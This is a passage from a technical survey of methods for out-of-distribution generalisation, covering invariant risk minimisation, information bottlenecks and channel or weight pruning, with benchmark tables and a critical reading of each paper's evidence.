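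A further problem with the practical version of IRM (IRMv1) is that it barely penalises a large network that fits its training data almost perfectly, whichever features the network uses. The penalty is the squared slope of each domain's loss with respect to the scale of the head. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves that if the total training loss is at most $\delta$, this penalty is at most $2L\delta$ in each domain, where $L$ limits how fast the slope can change. Intuitively, a smooth loss that can't go below zero must be nearly flat wherever it is close to zero.

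In a small regression, as the two training domains became more alike, the average squared error in IRMv1's weights rose from 0.49 to 1.42 on the core features and from 0.21 to 0.69 on the spurious features. On photographs and drawings, IRMv1 gave little or no improvement over ordinary training (ERM), scoring 75.5% against 76.7% on PACS and 58.4% against 57.7% on VLCS.

### What the training data must cover

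Ahuja and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error in every new domain unless the core features there take only values seen in training. The result holds when the core features are bounded in training and a gap separates the two classes.

For example, suppose two core features describe each animal, every training cow is at $(1,1)$ and every training camel is at $(-1,-1)$. The rules "cow if $x_1+x_2\ge0$" and "cow if $x_1+0.5x_2\ge0$" both fit the training data perfectly. For a new animal at $(1,-1.5)$, the first sum is −0.5 and the second is 0.25, so the first rule classifies it as a camel and the second as a cow. The training data would be the same whichever rule were true, so an algorithm that classifies this animal correctly under one rule would misclassify it under the other.

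The general proof works by tilting the true boundary. If every training example clears the boundary by at least $c$ and lies within a distance $r$ of the origin, adding any vector of length up to $c/2r$ to the boundary's weights leaves every example on the correct side, so infinitely many rules classify the training examples correctly. The result also applies to sparse methods, because a preference for few features is only another way of choosing among such rules.

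If the core features keep to familiar values, transfer depends on the spurious features. When every combination of core and spurious values in the new domain also occurs in training, ERM and IRM both succeed, even if they give weight to the background, because a rule that is right for every combination stays right when their frequencies change. Both methods fail when spurious features can take new values, because any non-zero weight on the background can outweigh the core features once the background is extreme enough.

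### How a bottleneck breaks the tie

In the last case, the bottleneck can help. In the two-feature example with $p=0.9$, a classifier with weights of 1 and 0.5 produces scores of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 with probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, so the score's entropy is 1.47 bits. If the spurious weight is zero, the score takes two equally likely values and its entropy is 1 bit. Both classifiers are perfect in training, so a penalty on entropy selects the one that ignores the background.

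The advantage shrinks as the shortcut becomes more reliable. The extra entropy is 0.47 bits when the background matches 90% of the time and 0.08 bits at 99%. When the background always matches, the extra entropy is zero, so an entropy penalty no longer favours shape on the training data.

Entropy is also unsuitable for gradual training, because a spurious weight of 0.001 adds the same 0.47 bits as a weight of 0.5. Variance changes smoothly, but on its own a variance penalty would favour a negative weight on the background, because the score's variance is 0.25 with weights of 1 and 0 but 0.11 with weights of 1 and −0.5. The classification loss has to prevent this by penalising a small gap between the classes. To match the gap of the classifier that ignores the background, the classifier with the negative weight would have to double its weights to 2 and −1, which would raise its variance to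 0.45, above the 0.25 of the first.

Ahuja and colleagues prove a general version for linear classification. They assume that each spurious feature is a linear function of the core features plus independent, bounded noise that averages to zero. The score of any linear classifier is then

$$(\text{a function of the core features})+(\text{spurious weights})\times(\text{noise}).$$

If the classifier is right for every value of the noise, it stays right without the noise term. Removing the term also lowers the penalty, because adding independent noise to a varying quantity always raises its entropy. Among the rules with the fewest errors, the one with the lowest entropy therefore gives the spurious features no weight.

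A bottleneck alone can keep the wrong features when the core features are only partly informative about the label. In another of the paper's examples, the label is the XOR of two core bits, with some noise, and a spurious bit copies the label with less noise. The two core bits take 2 bits to store and the spurious bit takes 1, so the bottleneck keeps the spurious bit. A non-linear backbone could compute the XOR and pass on a single bit, but the spurious bit would still predict the training labels better. An invariance requirement can exclude the spurious bit because its reliability varies between domains.

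The table lists where each method has a guarantee. In the classification rows, the core features keep to values seen in training.

| Task | Core features | Spurious features keep to seen values | ERM | IRM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM with bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Fully informative | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classification | Fully informative | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
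| Classification | Partly informative | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Classification | Partly informative | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Regression | Fully informative | Not required | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regression | Partly informative | Not required | No | Yes | No | Yes |

IRM with a bottleneck is the only method with a guarantee in every row, so Ahuja and colleagues recommend it when the kind of task is unknown.

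The guarantees cover only linear models. A non-linear network could pass its score through a step that outputs only 0 or 1. The output would then have an entropy of 1 bit for every perfect classifier, including those that fail on $(0,2)$, so entropy could no longer distinguish between them. Ahuja and colleagues suggest first recovering the underlying features from the image and then applying their linear method, but note that recovering the features is an unsolved problem without strong assumptions.

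They also show that the penalty can speed up training. In the two-feature example, gradient descent with ERM reaches the right classifier, but very slowly. With $p=0.9$ and a suitable penalty, the bottleneck reduces the ratio of the spurious weight to the core weight below 0.001 by a time when the ratio under ERM is still at least 0.09.

### Results with a variance penalty

Ahuja and colleagues first tested the methods on synthetic linear tasks. One is modelled on classifying cows and camels. Its animal features are fully informative about the label, but its background features are a hundred times larger numerically. With three training domains, ERM had an error rate of 42% and IRM 45%, while both bottleneck methods made no errors. When a random rotation mixed the features together, which would affect an L1 penalty, ERM with a bottleneck still made no errors.

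With six domains, ERM with a bottleneck was wrong 2% of the time. IRM with a bottleneck, which has the broadest guarantee, was wrong 43% of the time and had lost almost all the benefit of the penalty. On a partly informative task with six domains, the order reversed, as the theory predicts. IRM was wrong 14% of the time, IRM with a bottleneck 19%, ERM with a bottleneck 26% and ERM 33%, though the results varied widely between runs.

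The next table gives accuracy on images. Terra Incognita contains wildlife camera photographs, and the test used one unseen camera location. The COCO task puts objects on coloured backgrounds that match the object's class in 80% of training images. "Colour removed as a cue" means training on images whose colours have no connection to the label.

| Dataset | ERM | ERM with bottleneck | IRM | IRM with bottleneck | Colour removed as a cue |
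|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CS-CMNIST | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% | 99.0% |
| Coloured MNIST | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% | 70.4% |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% | not reported |
| COCO with colours | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% | not reported |

The CS-CMNIST gain of 11.5 points is the most convincing, because the experimenters chose the penalty using only data from the training domains. It still closes less than a third of the gap to 99.0%. It also isn't a clean test of the theory, because one training domain gives a tenth of its digits a random colour. Every pairing of digit and colour therefore occurs in training, and under the theory ERM should succeed with unlimited data. The penalty may be helping a network that has seen too few exceptions to the usual pairings, about 1,800 in 40,000 images. That is useful, but it is a different benefit from the one in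 the theorem.

On the original Coloured MNIST, the scores depend on tuning with data from the test domain. When the experimenters chose settings on training-domain data, all four methods scored between 16% and 19%. Even when tuned on test-domain data, ERM with a bottleneck reached only 50.2%, about chance on a two-class task. The best available penalty was most likely strong enough to erase nearly all the information in the representation, so the network's predictions were close to random, which gives higher accuracy than relying on colour.

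On Terra Incognita, adding the bottleneck raised ERM's score by 6.6 points, but the size of this gain is uncertain because ERM's standard deviation over three runs was 4.4 points. Adding the bottleneck to IRM made no clear difference. On the COCO task the bottleneck helped both methods, but IRM with the bottleneck scored lower than ERM with it, which Ahuja and colleagues attribute to a lack of tuning. In these experiments, ERM with the bottleneck did better than IRM with the bottleneck on every fully informative task where the two clearly differed.

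### Invariance as a quantity of information

Li and colleagues express the invariance requirement in bits as well. With $D$ for the domain, their invariant information bottleneck maximises

$$I(Z;Y)-\lambda\,I(Y;D\mid Z)-\beta\,I(Z;X).$$

The middle term is the information that the domain adds about the label once the features are known. It is zero if the features predict the label in the same way in every domain. To estimate it, the method trains two heads, one that sees only the features and one that also sees which domain the image came from. If the second head has a lower loss, the relation between features and label differs between domains, and the backbone learns to reduce the difference between the two losses. Unlike IRMv1, this works with non-linear heads. The method uses the variational bound for the last term.

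On CS-CMNIST the method scored 74.2%, slightly above the 71.8% for IRM with a bottleneck, but its standard deviation was 4.8 points. The other figures in that comparison are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Li and colleagues report 11.2% for ERM, about chance level for ten classes, and 58.5% for ERM with a bottleneck, whereas Ahuja and colleagues had reported 60.3% and 71.8%.

A second experiment trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with added coloured lines linked to the class. The test images had no lines. The invariant information bottleneck scored 71.0%, ERM with a bottleneck 69.7%, ERM 65.6% and IRM 42.7%, so most of the gain over ERM seems to come from the bottleneck. The paper's results for the method without each penalty are hard to rely on as a check, because the test scores, 69.5% without the invariance term and 66.9% without the bottleneck, are identical in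 the two experiments down to their standard deviations. At least one pair is probably a copying error.

The method averaged 64.9% accuracy across DomainBed's seven datasets, with each training domain held out in turn to choose settings. Li and colleagues list ERM at 63.2% and the best of the other 12 methods at 64.0%. Most of the gain over ERM comes from Terra Incognita (4.4 points), Coloured MNIST (3.2) and OfficeHome (2.9). The gain was 0.9 points on PACS, and there was none on VLCS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had reported 63.8% for ERM under the same procedure, and measured against that figure the average gain would be about one point.

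The penalty is also easy to set too high. On a dataset of rotated digits, raising $\beta$ from 0.0001 to 0.001 lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 63.2%. The values of $\beta$ that work are so small that the bottleneck can remove only a little information, and a value ten times too large may lower accuracy by far more than the method ever raises it.

### Conditioning on the label

In *Conditional Entropy Minimization Principle for Learning Domain Invariant Representation Features*, Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022) penalise $H(Z\mid Y)$, the entropy left in the features once the label is known. This entropy is low if all cows have similar features and higher if the features vary with the background.

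Their proof supposes that IRM has learned a mixture $Z=aZ_{\text{core}}+bZ_{\text{spu}}$, in which the two parts are independent given the label. If $Z$ and both parts also have a variance of 1 given the label, then $a^2+b^2=1$ and

$$H(Z\mid Y)\ \ge\ a^2H(Z_{\text{core}}\mid Y)+b^2H(Z_{\text{spu}}\mid Y).$$

They also assume that the core part has less entropy given the label than the spurious part. The right-hand side is then lowest when $b=0$, so a tight enough limit on $H(Z\mid Y)$ removes the spurious part entirely. The correct limit is $H(Z_{\text{core}}\mid Y)$, which nobody knows beforehand.

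The method depends heavily on the assumption about entropy, and a strong shortcut violates it. On Coloured MNIST, colour has 0.61 bits of entropy given the label, while the digit class has 0.81, so the penalty would keep colour. Consistent with this, the method scored 17.5% there, no better than ERM. On CS-CMNIST, the digit class has no entropy given the label, so the assumption holds, and the method scored 85.7%.

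That is 14 points above the bottleneck methods of Ahuja and colleagues. Nguyen and colleagues took the scores for those methods from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the methods. They also describe a network whose layers narrow from 256 features to 64, whereas the earlier network widened from 64 to 256, so some of the gain may come from the network. Their loss adds to the earlier one a term for $H(Y\mid Z)$, which amounts to a second classification loss. This term grows with the compression penalty, so it may keep a strong penalty from erasing useful features.

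Conditioning on the label reappears in Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*. They object that a charge on $I(Z;X)$ does not distinguish an object's meaning from cues tied to a domain, since such cues may predict the label in training. They charge for $I(Z;X\mid Y)$ instead. But because the features depend on the label only through the input,

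$$I(Z;X\mid Y)=I(Z;X)-I(Z;Y).$$

The new objective is therefore the old one with more weight on predicting the label, and it has the same bias towards a strong shortcut. Any protection against the shortcut must come from the other part of the method, which uses knowledge from outside the training images.

That knowledge comes from CLIP's frozen text encoder, which turns a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cow", into a fixed vector called the anchor. The image backbone learns to place images of cows, whether photographs or sketches, near the cow anchor and away from the others. In the paper's derivation, the upper bound on $I(Z;X\mid Y)$ reduces to a penalty on the angle between an image's features and its class's anchor. Earlier bottlenecks pulled features towards a standard normal distribution, which is unrelated to what the classes mean.

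To justify using text, Lyou and colleagues compared three image encoders with three text encoders on PACS. The image features carried substantial information about an image's style, while the text features carried almost none, even though the captions described the style. Networks trained to imitate text features also responded less to small changes in images from an unseen domain than networks trained to imitate image features.

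Lyou and colleagues report state-of-the-art accuracy on several benchmarks and with several types of backbone. The anchors specify where the network should map images of cows, but not which features it should use to recognise them. If every cow in training stands on grass, a backbone can map images to the cow anchor by detecting grass. Lyou and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that a large network may learn a separate way of mapping each domain to the same anchor, and they use the compression penalty to try to prevent this.

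### Few bits from many features

A limit on information can conflict with a limit on the number of features. In the earlier example, a majority vote of three independent core features raised accuracy from 70% to 78.4%. The vote and any single feature each take one bit to pass on, but the vote supplies 0.25 bits about the label and a single feature only 0.12, so a bottleneck favours the vote. Such a penalty can therefore encourage a backbone to draw on many parts of the image, provided that it combines them before passing anything on. In that case, the bottleneck is compatible with the view that robust transfer needs diverse features.

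The drawback is that the combination becomes fixed. Storing the three features separately takes about 2.95 bits, so a tight bottleneck discourages it. If one of them fails in a new domain, a head fitted there cannot reduce its weight, because the head receives only the vote. The last-layer retraining of Kirichenko and colleagues depends on a backbone that keeps such features separate, which a tight bottleneck could prevent.

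The same concern applies to new tasks. A representation with just enough information to tell cows from camels may lack what a later task needs to tell cows from sheep. Wang and others raised this objection in 2022 about contrastive learning, which trains a backbone to give similar features to different views of the same image. The objection is weaker when the domain changes but the labels stay the same. One way to address it is to leave the backbone uncompressed and apply the bottleneck to a small layer after it, fitted separately for each task. The backbone then keeps the information that the layer discards, but this approach gives up on changing what the backbone learns.

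## Masks and pruning inside the network

An information bottleneck limits how much information the features carry, but the experimenter cannot point to the parts of the network it has removed. A mask makes the removal explicit by assigning a number to each part of the network it covers. The network multiplies each part by its number, so 0 switches that part off. Pruning deletes the switched-off parts, usually to make the network smaller.

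Masking a network's channels reduces the number of features more directly than masking its weights. In a convolutional network, a channel is a grid of responses to one learned pattern across the image, and averaging the grid gives one feature. Masking a channel therefore removes a feature, whereas masking weights removes connections and usually leaves every feature in place. For example, randomly deleting half the weights in a layer with 640 inputs and 640 outputs leaves each output with about 320 inputs. All 640 features remain, and any of them may still respond to the background. The mask would have to cut all 640 of a feature's incoming weights to remove it.

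If a masked network does better in a new domain, the improvement may come from keeping the right parts or from having fewer parts, regardless of which ones remain. An experimenter can separate these explanations by comparing the mask with one of the same size chosen at random or by an ordinary pruning rule.

### Masks on features

*IMO* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) applies sparse masks to pretrained language models that classify text. The method learns the masks layer by layer to remove features that are irrelevant to the prediction, and a separate attention module gives more weight to useful words. Feng and colleagues train on one domain and test on several others, and they report that the method substantially outperforms strong baselines.

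With only one training domain, the masks cannot detect a spurious feature by comparing domains. They can drop a feature that contributes nothing in training, but a mask that keeps whatever helps prediction would keep the colour in Coloured MNIST, as an L1 penalty would.

Pei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning domain-invariant features through channel-level sparsification for Out-Of Distribution Generalization*, use several training domains. Their method, hierarchical causal dropout, computes the mask from the features:

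$$m=\sigma\bigl(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{BN}(W_1z))\bigr).$$

Here $z$ holds the averaged channels, BN rescales values across a batch, and $\sigma$ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. The network passes on $z$ multiplied by $m$, channel by channel. The mask can differ between images, and its values never reach 0, so it weakens channels but doesn't remove them. An L1 penalty pushes the mask values down, but the network may still use just as many channels, because the head can compensate with larger weights.

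Two further terms in the loss guide the mask. One penalises the information that the masked features carry about the domain, and the other rewards information about the class. Pei and colleagues estimate both from a matrix $K$ of similarities between the images in a batch, scaled so that its diagonal sums to 1, with entropy $S(K)=-\log_2\mathrm{tr}(K^2)$. If all 32 images in a batch have identical features, the entropy is 0 bits. If they form two equal and entirely distinct clusters, it is 1 bit, and if all 32 are entirely distinct, it is 5 bits. The information about the domain is

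$$S(K_z)+S(K_d)-S(K_{zd}),$$

where $K_d$ records which images share a domain and $K_{zd}$ combines the two matrices. If the two clusters are two hospitals, this gives $1+1-1=1$ bit. If each cluster contains equal numbers from both hospitals, it gives $1+1-2=0$.

The method also imitates a change of style by exchanging the mean and spread of each channel between images, and it penalises features that change as a result. Finally, it switches off a random 20% of the channels during training so that the classifier learns to use several independent ones. This step fits the argument for diverse features better than the argument for minimal ones.

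The table gives scores on Camelyon17 and on iWildCam, which involves identifying animals at camera locations not in the training data. Each range covers IRM, Group DRO and two other training objectives that penalise differences between domains.

| Starting point | Camelyon17 | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 71.6–76.1% | 28.5–28.8% |
| Bonsai | 64.8–76.4% | 25.8–27.6% |
| Hierarchical causal dropout | 84.3–86.6% | 31.1–33.1% |

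With Group DRO, the method scored 86.2% on Camelyon17, compared with 81.7% for DOREEN, the strongest rich-feature method there. Its standard deviations were two to three points, compared with five to ten for the baselines.

The source of the gain is unclear. The loss has six terms, and Pei and colleagues don't report a run without the mask, a comparison with a random mask or the number of channels that stay active. The style exchange alone might explain much of the gain on Camelyon17, where staining is probably the main difference between hospitals. Pei and colleagues present Bonsai as a rival sparse method based on decision trees, but they cite the paper by Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, whose Bonsai adds features. The table therefore includes no other sparse method.

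Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *SFP*, prune channels without using domain labels. They suppose that most training examples share a spurious feature and a minority lack it. Ordinary training then favours the majority, whose loss becomes lower. In their linear analysis, the difference in loss between the two groups is approximately

$$(p_i^2-p_o^2)(1-\sigma),$$

where $p_i$ and $p_o$ are the majority and minority shares and $\sigma$ measures how much the groups' features overlap. Because the shares add up to 1, the first factor is just $p_i-p_o$. It is 0.8 for a 90:10 split and zero for an even one.

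SFP flags an example as dominated by the spurious feature if its loss is below the previous average loss by more than $p_o(p_i-p_o)(1-\sigma)$, which is 0.04 with a 90:10 split and $\sigma=0.5$. It then weakens the network's response to the features of the flagged examples and prunes the directions in which the response is weakest. Bonsai also uses the loss to identify what a network relies on, but it then trains a new network to rely on something else.

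However, a model may have a low loss on a photograph of a cow because of the pasture or because the animal is large and clearly visible, and in the second case SFP would weaken a core feature. Wang and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 4.72% over other methods that alter a network's structure and up to 23.35% over methods that do not. These are the largest gains, so they are a poor guide to the typical benefit.

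### A sparsity budget for invariant training

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (*Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, 2022) use a mask to address IRM's failure in large networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. They prove that a linear model can reach zero loss and zero invariance penalty without using any core feature if the spurious and random features alone outnumber the training examples.

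Their method, Sparse IRM, limits the size of the mask throughout training:

$$\min_{w,m}\ \sum_e R^e(w,m)+\lambda J(w,m)\quad\text{subject to}\quad m_i\in\{0,1\},\ \ \sum_i m_i\le K.$$

The invariance penalty $J$ is either the IRMv1 penalty or the REx penalty, which is the variance of the loss across domains. Gradient descent cannot adjust a mask of zeros and ones directly, so the method gives each entry a probability of being 1. At each step, it draws a mask using a smooth approximation, adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent, and reduces them if their sum exceeds $K$.

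For a linear model with a mask on its features, Zhou and colleagues prove that Sparse IRM finds exactly the core features with high probability. The theorem assumes that the budget $K$ equals the number of core features and that the number of examples exceeds a constant plus a multiple of $\ln d$, where $d$ is the total number of features. The logarithm arises for the same reason as in the theorem of Aaronson and colleagues.

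In the proof, the invariance penalty identifies sets that include a spurious feature, because that feature's relation to the label differs between the domains. A set that replaces a core feature with a random one predicts less accurately. The sparsity budget prevents overfitting by limiting the number of candidate sets, so a bad set is unlikely to look good by chance.

Zhou and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, that a small network has no room for all the spurious and random features, so it has to rely on the core ones. This can't be enough when there is a strong shortcut such as colour, because a small network still has room for that feature.

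The neural network experiments differ from the theorem in an important way, because the mask covers weights instead of features and keeps half of them. The table shows accuracy on test data where the spurious correlation is reversed. The first two datasets use networks with 640 units per hidden layer and 50,000 training images, and the last two use a ResNet-18. "Objects on colours" places photographed objects on coloured backgrounds, and "Photos with digits" joins each photograph to a misleading digit.

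| Training | Coloured MNIST | Ten-class version | Objects on colours | Photos with digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 22.6% | 28.1% | 51.6% | 39.5% |
| ERM with a mask | 23.5% | 30.1% | 54.4% | 40.1% |
| IRMv1 | 60.2% | 57.5% | 72.5% | 51.3% |
| IRMv1 with a mask (Sparse IRM) | 73.6% | 69.5% | 87.4% | 63.9% |
| ERM, spurious feature removed from the data | 74.5% | 75.7% | 87.9% | 83.7% |

The mask adds 0.6 to 2.8 points without an invariance penalty and 12 to 15 points with IRMv1. Limiting the number of weights therefore does little against a shortcut by itself, but it helps a lot when the training method has another way to detect the shortcut.

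Zhou and colleagues' results for narrower networks provide a rough control for size, though they did not test a random mask. On Coloured MNIST, a dense network with 390 units per layer has about 305,000 weights, slightly fewer than the 331,000 that Sparse IRM keeps in the wider network. The dense network scored 63.2% with IRMv1, about ten points below Sparse IRM. With REx the gap was only three points, 68.8% against 71.8%. Which weights are kept therefore seems to matter, as well as how many, but the size of the effect depends on the penalty.

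In another test, the researchers trained a small network to predict an image's colour from the features of each Coloured MNIST model. It was right 89.2% of the time with IRMv1's features and 50.0% of the time, which is chance, with Sparse IRM's. The mask had removed colour from the backbone itself, which a sparse head doesn't do. This is good evidence that a weight mask can remove a spurious feature, but it doesn't show that the network used fewer features overall.

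### Searching a trained network for a better part

In 2021, Dinghuai Zhang and others proposed that even a network that relies heavily on spurious features contains a smaller network that does better in new domains. Their method, modular risk minimisation, trains the full network, learns which weights to keep, and then trains only those.

Wang and colleagues object that this search relies on data from outside the biased training distribution. If so, it shows that a better subnetwork exists, but not that anyone could find it from the training domains alone. They also cite the 2021 paper's admission that sparse weights do not necessarily make a model use few spurious features.

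Zhou and colleagues tested the method together with IRMv1. It raised accuracy from 60.2% to 69.3% on Coloured MNIST and from 51.3% to 56.7% on photographs with digits. But it lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 55.9% on the ten-class version of Coloured MNIST and from 72.5% to 58.4% on objects with coloured backgrounds. They suggest that the full network already relied on spurious features, so pruning permanently removed weights that core features needed. Sparse IRM limits the network from the start to avoid this problem. The comparison comes from the developers of Sparse IRM, but the large loss on one dataset shows that searching a trained network can sharply reduce accuracy.

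### Pruning weights on which domains disagree

Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, also search a trained network, but they use only the training domains and never change the surviving weights. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a network by ERM and freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight an adjustable number $\lambda_i$, which sets its probability of staying in the network.
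3. At intervals, compute how each training domain would change each weight to reduce its own loss, and check whether the domains agree on the direction.
4. Raise the probability of keeping weights on which they agree, and lower it for the others.
5. Adjust the $\lambda_i$ to reduce the training loss plus a penalty for missing the target size, and finally delete every weight whose probability is below one half.

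With $g_k$ for the gradient of the loss in domain $k$ and $K$ training domains, the score of a weight is

$$S=-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{j<k}\mathrm{sign}(g_j)\,\mathrm{sign}(g_k).$$

The method averages $S$ over time and uses $\lambda_i-\alpha S$ in place of $\lambda_i$. With three training domains, $S$ is $-1$ when all three agree and $\tfrac13$ when one differs from the other two. For a weight with $\lambda_i=0$ and $\alpha=1$, the probability of staying is 73% if the domains always agree and 42% if they never do. The objective is

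$$L+c\,(\text{expected share of weights kept}-\text{target share})^2,$$

where $L$ is the ordinary training loss and $c$ changes during training.

Sazdar and colleagues interpret agreement as a sign that a weight encodes a core feature. A shortcut equally useful in every training domain would also produce agreement, so the method would protect it. The score is also difficult to apply to a trained network, because at an exact minimum of the pooled loss the domains' gradients for each weight add up to zero and so cannot all point the same way. The score can show full agreement only if the network is away from that minimum, for example because the gradients come from small batches or the mask has disturbed the network.

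The next table shows accuracy on unseen domains with a ResNet-50. One of the datasets, DomainNet, has 345 classes in six styles. MIRO keeps a network's features close to those of its pretrained version, and SWAD averages weights over training.

| Method | Weights removed | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0% | 85.7% | 77.4% | 67.7% | 54.2% | 43.6% | 65.7% |
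| IRM | 0% | 84.4% | 78.1% | 66.6% | 47.9% | 35.7% | 62.5% |
| Group DRO | 0% | 84.1% | 77.2% | 66.9% | 47.0% | 33.7% | 61.8% |
| CORAL | 0% | 86.0% | 77.7% | 68.6% | 46.4% | 41.8% | 64.1% |
| MIRO | 0% | 85.4% | 79.0% | 70.5% | 50.4% | 44.3% | 65.9% |
| SWAD | 0% | 88.1% | 79.1% | 70.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% | 66.9% |
| Domain-aware pruning | 20% | 85.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% | 53.2% | 44.5% | 65.9% |
| Domain-aware pruning | 40% | 87.8% | 76.8% | 69.9% | 51.1% | 43.9% | 65.9% |
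| Domain-aware pruning | 60% | 87.2% | 75.1% | 65.9% | 48.2% | 42.6% | 63.8% |
| Domain-aware pruning | 80% | 86.0% | 72.8% | 62.3% | 46.4% | 43.5% | 62.2% |

Five other dense methods averaged between 62.6% and 63.9%. With 20% or 40% of its weights removed, the pruned network therefore matches MIRO on average and beats every other dense method except SWAD. But the ERM network it started from already beat all the other dense methods except MIRO and SWAD, and pruning added only 0.2 points to its average. Sazdar and colleagues trained this ERM network themselves and copied the other dense scores from earlier work, which may explain why the ERM network leads on Terra Incognita by nearly four points. All the named dense methods date from 2022 or earlier, so the table doesn't show how pruning compares with newer ones.

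Pruning hurts on Terra Incognita at every level, with losses that grow from 1.0 point to 7.8. The ERM network is a point better than the network with 20% of its weights removed, although the paper's text describes the pruned network as the best method on this benchmark. Results on VLCS also get steadily worse, by 0.2 to 4.6 points. On OfficeHome, pruning helps at 20% and 40% but lowers the score by 1.8 points at 60% and 5.4 at 80%. PACS is the only benchmark where pruning helps at every level.

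The best level is therefore 40% on PACS and OfficeHome, 20% on DomainNet, and no pruning on VLCS and Terra Incognita. Finding the best level without test data would be difficult, because accuracy on the training domains stays nearly perfect as the network shrinks. The results suggest that modest pruning is safe, since pruning 20% never lowers test accuracy by more than a point.

The method can also prune networks trained with another method for generalising to new domains. On OfficeHome, removing 60% of the weights raised a CORAL network's accuracy from 65.4% to 68.7%. But the main table lists an unpruned CORAL network at 68.6%, so pruning may only have made up for poor training. For MIRO, the best gain was 1.3 points on PACS and 0.4 on OfficeHome, where removing 80% of the weights lowered accuracy by 5.6 points.

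### Fewer weights or better-chosen weights

Unlike most work on masks, this study tested random and ordinary pruning at the same sizes. Magnitude pruning, the most common rule, deletes the weights closest to zero. All the methods started from ERM networks, with no retraining of the weights afterwards.

| Weights removed | PACS, random | PACS, magnitude | PACS, domain-aware | OfficeHome, random | OfficeHome, magnitude | OfficeHome, domain-aware |
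|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.0% | 84.2% | 85.8% | 2.2% | 67.6% | 69.0% |
| 40% | 22.0% | 84.3% | 87.8% | 1.0% | 67.0% | 69.9% |
| 60% | 13.7% | 82.3% | 87.2% | 1.0% | 63.2% | 65.9% |
| 80% | 10.3% | 46.9% | 86.0% | 1.5% | 17.8% | 62.3% |

Magnitude pruning is a better control than random pruning, because deleting a fifth of a trained network's weights at random reduces its accuracy almost to chance. At 40%, magnitude pruning leaves accuracy within a point of the unpruned network, which scores 84.4% on PACS and 67.7% on OfficeHome in this comparison. Having fewer weights therefore didn't help by itself, and the gain came from how the learned mask selected them. The size of the gain on PACS is uncertain, because the earlier table lists the unpruned network at 85.7%, which would reduce the gain at 40% from 3.4 points to 2.1.

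The domain-aware score probably doesn't explain the gain either. When Sazdar and colleagues set $\alpha$ to zero, so that the mask learned only from the training loss and the target size, accuracy was nearly the same at low levels of pruning. At high levels, accuracy fell further without the score. But most of the gain appears at low and moderate levels, where a mask that ignores disagreement between domains may do almost as well.

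Learning the mask is a form of training, since choosing which weights to delete can change a network's predictions as much as adjusting them. The mask had up to 100,000 training steps, while magnitude pruning had none. A fairer control would train the dense network for the same number of additional steps, or learn a mask without pushing it to keep fewer weights. Without such a control, the improvement at 20% and 40% could come from the extra training rather than from sparsity.

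Removing whole filters, the units that produce channels, is closer to feature minimality, and there is a little evidence about this too. Sazdar and colleagues quote results for an earlier method that deleted half of a network's filters and then retrained it. The pruned network scored 84.5% on PACS, about the same as Sazdar and colleagues' own unpruned network, and 80.7% when 70% of its filters were removed. Half the filters were apparently unnecessary for this task, but removing them did not help the network transfer.

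### Large learning rates as a common cause

Robust networks may also be easy to prune because the same training conditions produce both properties. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. They trained most of their networks until they classified every training example correctly, then tested them on data where the spurious feature no longer predicted the label.

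They also measured prunability, the share of that accuracy a network keeps after losing some of its neurons or filters, averaged over removals from 10% to 90%. The table shows the lowest and highest values across learning rates. Both measures generally rose with the learning rate.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Prunability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, ten classes | ResNet-18 | 68.3–91.5% | 0.25–0.77 |
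| Two digits, one of them misleading | ResNet-50 | 42.0–95.7% | 0.23–0.50 |
| Photos with digits | ResNet-18 | 26.2–47.5% | 0.31–0.74 |
| CelebA, worst group | Swin Transformer | 40.9–48.2% | 0.34–0.61 |

The proposed explanation is that the network follows the shortcut early in training, so it fails on the rare training examples that contradict it. Large steps make the network's outputs grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in both its correct and incorrect answers.

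In a two-class task, suppose the winning class leads by a margin of 1. A wrong answer then has a loss of 1.31 and a right one 0.31. If the margin grows to 5, the losses become 5.01 and 0.007. When the exceptions are 2.5% of the data, their share of the total loss rises from about 10% to 95%. The next training steps therefore mainly correct the exceptions, which pushes the network away from the shortcut. Automatic feature reweighting has a similar effect because it gives more weight to examples the network gets wrong. Neither a larger margin nor reweighting can help if the training data contain no exceptions.

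Barsbey and colleagues found that accuracy and prunability began to rise at learning rates too low to make the network's activations sparser. They conclude that sparse activation is a by-product of large learning rates, not the reason these networks generalise better. They also report that robustness and compressibility need not occur together when the weights of several networks are averaged.

Sparsity also had no special role in their comparison with other training settings. On Coloured MNIST with a ResNet-18, varying the strength of an L1 penalty gave a best result of 90.3%, while varying the learning rate gave 92.2%. Varying the batch size, the momentum or a squared penalty gave between 89.7% and 91.2%. These are the best scores on the test distribution, so they are all optimistic. They still show that an L1 penalty can coincide with a large improvement in robustness even when settings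 that don't directly favour zero weights do about as well.

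## Sparse autoencoder features as a basis for transfer

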